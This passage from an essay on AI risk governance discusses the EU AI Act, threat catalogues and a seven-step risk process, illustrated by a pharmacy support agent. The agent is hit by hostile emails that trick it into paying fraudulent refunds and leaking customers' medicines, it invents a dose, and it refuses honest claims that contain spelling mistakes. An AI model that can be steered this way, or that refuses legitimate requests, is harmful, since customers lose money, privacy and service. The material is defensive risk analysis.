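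When incidents are kept secret, a regulator that hears of them only from the news can't compare them or warn others. But a central file of unfixed weaknesses would attract spies, so reports should describe the type of attack and its effects, and leave out the exact text that made it work unless the regulator asks for it.

### Restricted models and equal defence

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Everyone else, including nearly every hospital and school, had to face the same attackers without it. A private company therefore made a decision that affects who gets robbed. None of the five articles gives defenders a right of access. If anything, Article 55 supports restricting access, since that is one way to reduce systemic risk.

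Equal access to a model that finds software flaws would not protect every organization equally. A clinic without a security team can do little with such a model. It needs someone else to find and fix the flaws in the software it uses, and to help it install the patches. A large bank that writes its own software would lose much more than the clinic if it were denied access, because nobody else can search its code.

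The case for restriction is strongest if the developer gives priority to software that many people rely on, publishes its admission criteria, and lets outsiders appeal. Volunteers who maintain such software need money as well as reports. The restriction should also end once criminals can obtain a comparable open-weight model, because it then mainly holds back defenders who obey the rules. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months.

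### Compliance without protection

Security teams have long complained that a company can pass every inspection and still be easy to breach. The AI Act is open to the same complaint because it relies heavily on documents that providers write about themselves. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones under Annex III that need assessment by an outside body. The maker of a recruitment program will decide for itself whether the remaining risks are acceptable, even though it has a financial interest in selling the program.

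Defenders of the Act can point to duties that are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Article 9 requires tests against thresholds chosen in advance, Article 73 requires reports of actual harm, and the AI Office can examine general-purpose models itself. These help only if authorities have enough skilled staff to read the reports and repeat some of the tests. That capacity is in doubt, since the Omnibus cites slow national preparations as a reason for the delay. An authority could learn more by sending a few hundred hostile emails to a sample of systems than by collecting risk assessments from all of them.

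### Vague words and late standards

These articles rely heavily on the words "appropriate", "adequate" and "acceptable", which a programmer can't test for. Cozzupoli and Salomon wrote in 2024 that both regulation and best practice depended on ethical guidelines, many of them "still in their infancy". They nevertheless prefer rules that state an outcome and leave the method open, because technology changes faster than law. A 2024 statute that prescribed particular defences against prompt injection would probably have included several that attackers have since broken.

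Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail for the EU AI Act's requirements. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes EN 18228, a new standard that turns Article 9 into a defined process. In legal scholarship, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for whether protection is appropriate and up to date, and links them to ethics by treating fundamental rights as a measure of risk.

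Official help has been slow. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* dates the draft to 26 September, about eight weeks late. The larger difficulty is that even finished standards can't settle how much harm is acceptable. A standard can require the maker of a skin cancer classifier to measure missed tumours separately for each group of patients, but how many missed tumours are acceptable depends on a judgement about people's interests, not on engineering.

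### Whether security displaces fairness

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, worried that the government was neglecting harms that already affect people in favour of more dramatic ones. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

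The change is defensible because an institute with limited staff does better work on cyberattacks and weapons if it doesn't also have to study hiring software, and British equality law still forbids discrimination by companies that use AI. But specialisation is harmless only if another body has the staff and technical access to take over the work the institute drops. An equality regulator can't easily test a model that its developer shows only to the security institute.

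The European timetable is stronger evidence for the worry than the British name is. The duties to test and secure the most capable models are in force, and the Commission is asking questions under them. But organisations that use high-risk systems don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights until December 2027. The Omnibus did move some protections of individuals forward, including the ban on intimate images and the wider permission to look for bias. Even so, the Act's protection for job applicants whom a program rejects unfairly starts later than its duty to protect model weights from theft.

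Separating the two subjects can also hide the conflict between them. If an agent learns to distrust unusual emails and so refuses honest claims more often, a team that measures only fraud will record an improvement.

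## Combining risk management and ethical rules in one process

Three people at the pharmacy look after its support agent. A programmer counts how many hostile emails succeed, the head pharmacist watches for wrong doses, and a lawyer checks how the agent uses customer data. If the programmer makes the agent more suspicious of unusual emails, the other two may never hear of the honest claims it then refuses. They need one process for making such decisions together.

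### What a security logic has to decide

A security logic is the set of rules an organisation uses to decide what to protect, against what, for whose sake, and how much protection is enough. Most companies have one without writing it down. They protect what they own, pay for protection as long as it saves more than it costs, and let management accept the remaining risk. This works well when the company itself would bear the harm.

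When an AI system can hurt other people, the logic also has to answer four questions.

- Whose harm counts?
- Which risks may the organisation trade against a benefit?
- Which risks may it not trade, however large the benefit?
- Who answers for the risk that remains?

The answers amount to a new logic only if they change some decisions. If the pharmacy considered all four questions but always did what was cheapest for itself, the process would add paperwork and change nothing else. The pharmacy's records should also show an outsider why it accepted one risk and refused another. Many parts of this process are not new. European data protection law, for example, already requires some organisations to assess risks to the people whose data they use.

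### Two catalogues of threats and harms

The idea of using security methods for ethical aims is older than ChatGPT. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) proposed threat modelling, design reviews, penetration tests and incident response as tools for responsible AI. One reason was that ethical safeguards can fail under attack. A developer can make a model's explanations look fair when its decisions aren't, and explanations can reveal private details from the training data.

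In December 2025, Cisco published a much larger attempt, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). It defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems against unauthorised use and attacks on their availability and integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values. The report lists 19 objectives that attackers may pursue, 40 techniques and 112 more specific variants, along with 25 kinds of harmful content. Testers can combine the lists, for example by trying several jailbreaks to see whether any makes a model write hate speech.

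This catalogue would have helped the pharmacy find the made-up dosage, because it includes false statements and unauthorised medical advice. It doesn't clearly cover an agent that refuses refunds to customers who make spelling mistakes. The definition of safety mentions fairness, but the 25 categories concern what a system writes or shows, and a polite refusal contains nothing harmful. The split refund doesn't fit well either, because the 19 objectives describe what attackers want and no attacker was involved.

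Chang and colleagues let each organisation set its own priorities, and suggest basing them on business needs, appetite for risk, the industry's usual threats, legal duties and the system's architecture. Of these five factors, only legal duties clearly concern people outside the company. The first release also lacks a full set of protections for each objective, which Cisco intends to add.

In the report's comparison, Cisco's framework fully covers all seven dimensions, and no rival fully covers more than one. This is weak evidence because Cisco chose the dimensions and gave the scores. The numbering is also inconsistent. Objective 5 is manipulation of a system in the main text but persistence, meaning that an attacker keeps a foothold, in the appendix. Companies that want to exchange warnings in a common language could easily misunderstand each other.

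PLOT4AI, the Practical Library of Threats for Artificial Intelligence, has a wider scope. Its creator, Barberá, reports in *PLOT4AI 2.0* (2025) that the first edition, from 2022, contained 86 threats. The second has 138 and includes generative models and agents. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the library's eight domains, which include cybersecurity, privacy, discrimination, fundamental rights and accountability. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) calls PLOT4AI the only threat modelling resource that explicitly covers both privacy and AI, and says that other methods made for AI deal almost entirely with security.

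The library consists of cards, each with a question for the team and some recommendations. *Auditing AI systems in practice* reprints the cards of the first edition. One is about groups that a system might treat worse than others, which at the pharmacy would include customers who misspell words. Another covers the risk that people who supervise a system may come to accept whatever it decides, as the pharmacy's staff did with refunds. A third contains a recommendation to give everyone affected a way to contest a decision, including people who were never the target of the data collection, such as the father whose daughter orders his medicine.

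Some cards also include advice to consider abandoning a system whose risks a team can't reduce, but they don't specify how much risk is too much. *PriMod4AI* (2026), which proposes a different tool, criticises the first edition's questionnaire for not following the stages of a system's life or systematically linking threats to the system's parts. Barberá describes the second edition as based on the life cycle, so it may have fixed the first of these problems. There is little evidence from the use of PLOT4AI in practice. Its page in the OECD's catalogue shows no use cases, and the OECD does not vet the tools it lists.

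| | Cisco's framework | PLOT4AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Attackers' objectives and methods, harmful content | Questions about security, privacy, fairness, safety and oversight |
| Harm without an attacker | Mostly harmful or false content | Also discrimination, over-reliance and poor data |
| Acceptable level of risk | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |
| Harm that no benefit can justify | No general rule | Advice to consider stopping if the team can't reduce the risk |
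| Responsibility for what remains | People must stay accountable | The organisation answers, and the team identifies who decides |

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) addresses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sorts risk factors by where a system is used, how developers built it and how an organisation deploys it. Like the two catalogues, it helps a team find what could go wrong, but the pharmacy still needs a rule for deciding what to do about it.

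### Seven steps

The following process combines methods for finding risks with rules for deciding what to do about them. It is a synthesis and does not appear in full in any source.

1. **Define the permitted use.** The team writes down the tasks, the users and the conditions for which it will approve the system. This is Khlaaf's operational design domain.
2. **List hazards with and without an attacker.** The team goes through STRIDE with the agent among the adversaries, then through a broader list such as PLOT4AI. Qi and colleagues supply the reason for doing both.
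3. **Assess harm to the operator and to affected people separately.** *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) provides criteria for the affected people. It takes three from the United Nations' principles for business: how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can put it right. It adds likelihood as a fourth. Keeping two accounts that nobody adds together is part of the synthesis.
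4. **Apply fixed limits.** The team rules out some harms regardless of the gain. The EU's AI Act offers a model. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain that it avoids the worst risks by prohibition, reduces high ones through requirements, and accepts the rest. The test for choosing a company's own limits, described below, is part of the synthesis.
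5. **Reduce what remains.** The team adds protections until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is ordinary risk management. Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a report for the European Data Protection Board's expert programme, applies the same sequence to privacy risks from LLMs.
6. **Assign an owner.** One named person answers for each remaining risk and can switch off the function that causes it. PLOT4AI makes the organisation responsible for accepting a risk. The single name and the power to stop are part of the synthesis.
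7. **Test, monitor and revise.** The team repeats the process when the system, the attacks or the affected people change. Barberá's report also ends with review and continuous monitoring.

In step 4, a harm needs a fixed limit if it is serious, it falls on people who have not agreed to the risk, and nobody can undo it. All three conditions must hold, because otherwise the limits would soon forbid most useful systems. A late parcel needs no fixed limit because the harm is not serious, surgery needs none because the patient has agreed to the risk, and a wrong charge needs none because the shop can repay the customer.

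The limit removes an ability instead of setting a maximum probability of a leak. A rule such as "no more than one leak in ten years" would require the pharmacy to predict what attackers will do, which it can't do reliably. But it can check directly whether the agent has access to a piece of information.

### The pharmacy's decision

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The permitted use is to answer questions about orders and to refund damaged or missing goods. Hostile emails have increased to 500 a month. An average of 2.5 of them succeed each month at the earlier success rate of 0.5 percent.

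**Refund fraud.** With the limit of one 200-euro refund per email, the expected loss is at most 500 euros a month, but some months will be worse. If the attempts are independent, the pharmacy loses more than 1,000 euros in about one month in 24, even if every fraudster takes the full 200. A fraudster who finds an email that always works could take up to the limit of 1,000 euros every day until someone notices. The pharmacy compares refunds with its delivery records every week, which caps this loss at about 7,000 euros. The owner may accept the risk because the money is hers. She decides that the business could survive such a loss and that the agent saves more than the fraud costs.

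**Leaked medical details.** Suppose the agent can look up any order, and each successful email reveals one customer's medicines to a stranger. Each leak costs the pharmacy 40 euros in staff time, so at an expected 30 leaks a year, its expected loss is 100 euros a month. That is less than its expected loss from fraud, but it leaves out the harm to the 30 customers a year whose illnesses are revealed to strangers.

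This harm meets all three conditions for a fixed limit. Someone could lose a job or a relationship, the customers never agreed to it, and it can't be undone once a stranger has learned a diagnosis. So the pharmacy owner can't accept it for the reasons she used for refunds, and the agent has to lose access to the information.

The programmer first suggests restricting each lookup to the orders of a customer who has confirmed her identity. This stops most strangers, but a former partner who still reads her email could pass the check. So the pharmacy also removes the names of medicines from what the agent can look up, leaving only the order number, the delivery status and the price. Software sends every reply to the address stored with the order. The agent starts each email with no memory of the others, since customers often name their medicines when they write.

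About 40 of the 300 emails a day need an answer that includes a medicine, and staff now write those answers. At three minutes each and 25 euros an hour, this costs 50 euros a day, or about 1,500 euros a month. The pharmacy spends that to avoid losing 100 euros itself, so the new logic has changed a decision. If it can't afford the staff time, it has to stop answering such questions by email.

One could try to reach the same result by putting a price v on each customer's harm. Removing the names pays if

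2.5 · (40 + v) > 1,500

which means that v has to exceed 560 euros. But a customer whose employer learns of an HIV treatment may lose far more than that, while a customer whose neighbour learns of hay fever tablets may hardly care. An average price would hide the people who stand to lose most.

**Wrong doses and unfair refusals.** A made-up dose can injure a customer, so the pharmacy's second limit is that a pharmacist must read every reply that mentions a dose before it goes out. The software that picks out these replies can miss unusual wording, so this limit is less secure than one that withholds information.

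Unfair refusals are reversible, so they don't need a fixed limit. In a test with honest claims, the agent refused 4 percent of those written without mistakes and 10 percent of those with many. The agent still grants refunds, but a pharmacy employee now handles every claim it would refuse. Customers whose honest claims the agent would have refused wait a day instead of losing the money. The pharmacy can compare waiting times for claims with few and many spelling mistakes, without collecting data on anyone's disability.

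| Hazard | Harm to the pharmacy | Harm to others | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | About 500 euros a month | Slight | Accept, with limits and a weekly check | Owner of the business |
| Leaked medicines | About 100 euros a month | Serious, can't be undone | Fixed limit: the agent can't look up medicines | Head pharmacist |
| Made-up dose | Lost trust, possible claims | Serious, may be permanent | Fixed limit: a pharmacist reads such replies | Head pharmacist |
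| Unfair refusal | A few lost customers | Moderate, reversible | Reduce: staff decide all refusals | Head of customer service |

Some risk remains in every row. For instance, someone can still guess the medicine from an unusually high price, and the head pharmacist has to know that she is responsible for this risk. The pharmacy also decides in advance to reopen the assessment if there is a new version of the model or if the success rate rises above 1 percent, which would double the expected fraud. If anyone learns another person's medicines through the agent, staff switch off the lookup the same day.

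### Values that don't share a scale

Privacy, health, equal treatment and money differ in kind, and a critic could object that the process only appears to compare them. A table with a column of decisions can make an arbitrary choice look like a calculation. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the AI Act, which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but also applies the term to fundamental rights. They think this definition can work for rights if the assessor starts with severity and weighs the harm against the system's purpose. They also say the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating the risk.

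The best reply is that the process needs very few such comparisons. The pharmacy measures its own losses in euros and describes harm to customers in words and by the number of people affected. Fixed limits decide the cases where trading one against the other would be most troubling. People who disagree about the exact value of privacy can still agree that saving staff time does not justify revealing someone's illness.

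This reply doesn't help when two serious harms conflict. An agent that sees the names of medicines might notice that a customer has ordered two that are dangerous together. If the pharmacy hides the names, it protects her privacy but loses a chance to protect her health. Separate software could check for such combinations, but someone would still have to decide how much personal data it may use. Lawmakers face the same problem. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work but permits them for medical or safety reasons, so lawmakers had to weigh interests even to set its fixed limits.

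The numbers are also open to manipulation. The pharmacy could truthfully report three different probabilities for the same attacks.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An incoming email leads to a successful attack | 0.03% |
| A hostile email succeeds | 0.5% |
| At least one attack succeeds in a month | 92% |

A company that wants to look safe will choose the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and expect it if providers and deployers can choose the method themselves. The pharmacy can reduce the temptation by settling on the event and the period before it measures anything, but only an outside rule would stop a company that wants to mislead.

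### Whether a broad scope weakens security

Security specialists may fear that work on fairness and dosage will take time away from passwords and patches. In a small company, this is reasonable. Two programmers who spend ten minutes on each of PLOT4AI's 138 cards need 23 hours, and they could restrict the agent's lookups in less time. Experts might also have other priorities. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, a risk management framework for agents came tenth in importance, behind several technical protections, but fourth in cost-effectiveness.

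People have also disagreed about scope in government. Qi and colleagues describe a debate over the US AI Safety Institute. Some participants worried about expanded definitions of safety, while others thought the institute couldn't meet its aims without them. In nuclear energy, negotiators dealt with accidents and malicious acts separately, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that the communities working on each cooperate more closely.

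A combined process doesn't require a single team, however. The programmer can keep testing hostile emails while the pharmacist checks doses, and they need to meet only to agree on the list of hazards, the limits and the changes that affect both. That meeting would have caught the suspicious agent that refuses honest claims. It also prevents a misunderstanding that Qi and colleagues warn about, in which researchers call for rules on "AI safety" and intend the term to include attacks, but officials interpret it more narrowly and leave them out.

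The reply is least convincing about money. A shared list shows that security and fairness compete for the same budget, but it doesn't increase that budget. Hazards that are easy to measure will probably have an advantage, because it is easier for a programmer to show that fraud fell by 300 euros than for anyone to show that customers were treated more fairly. The process could also delay urgent work, so the pharmacy should let its programmer close a dangerous gap immediately and discuss the side effects afterwards.

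### Security as a reason for surveillance

Once an organisation treats something as a security problem, it can justify watching people. The pharmacy has a good reason to notice customers who complain unusually often, because a fraudster may be testing the agent. A company might then offer to combine complaint records from hundreds of shops and give each customer a fraud score. People with chronic illnesses would get worse scores despite doing nothing wrong, because they order more and therefore complain more.

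The process can address this by treating a protective measure as a system with its own hazards. The score could save the pharmacy at most the 500 euros a month that it loses to fraud, which is about six cents for each of the 8,000 customers under observation. A PLOT4AI card in *Auditing AI systems in practice* describes the legal principle of proportionality, which requires that the advantages of limiting a right outweigh the disadvantages and that an organisation collect only adequate and relevant data. The shared score fails this test, but a count of complaints that the pharmacy keeps to itself and deletes after three months probably passes. Cisco's catalogue lists surveillance, such as logging sensitive conversations, as an objective of attackers, and a company can also do this to its own customers.

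But the pharmacy would judge whether its own measures are proportionate, and it has an interest in finding that they are. The benefit of surveillance is also hard to disprove, because the company credits the score if fraud falls and asks for more data if it rises. The difficulty is greater with governments, which can keep both the threat and the results secret. A fixed limit on collecting certain data helps only if the people who want the data can't lift the limit themselves, so a court or other outside authority has to be able to enforce it.

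### When everybody is responsible

Suppose information about a customer's medicines leaks after all. The provider had updated the model, a programmer had restored the names for a test, the manager had approved the test without reading the details, and the pharmacist had assumed that the programmer would remove the names again. Each can blame someone else. Involving more people in the process makes this more likely, and the catalogues don't settle who is responsible. Chang and colleagues want actions to be transparent, auditable and controllable so that people remain accountable, but they don't say which person should be responsible for which risk.

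The owner in step 6 is meant to prevent this. The head pharmacist is responsible for leaked medicines, so nobody may restore the names without her signature, and she can switch off the lookup without asking the manager. Others may advise her, but she remains responsible. If she asks for money to reduce the risk and the manager refuses, the manager signs for that decision and becomes the owner.

Being named as a risk's owner gives the pharmacist no power over the company that supplies the model, though. She can test each new version before the agent uses it if the provider announces it and keeps the old one available. A large bank may be able to negotiate those conditions, but a small pharmacy usually has to accept the standard terms. A company might also name a junior employee as the owner to have someone to blame, so the owner should be senior enough to stop the system. In a small business,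 this may mean that one person owns nearly every risk and has no colleague to check her work.

An internal owner doesn't compensate anyone either. The father whose illness became known needs someone to complain to, an explanation he can understand, and a company that pays for the harm. The pharmacy can give him a contact and insure itself against such claims. If the provider caused the leak, he may still have to wait while the two companies argue about who pays. Only a law or contract that makes one of them pay first would prevent that delay.
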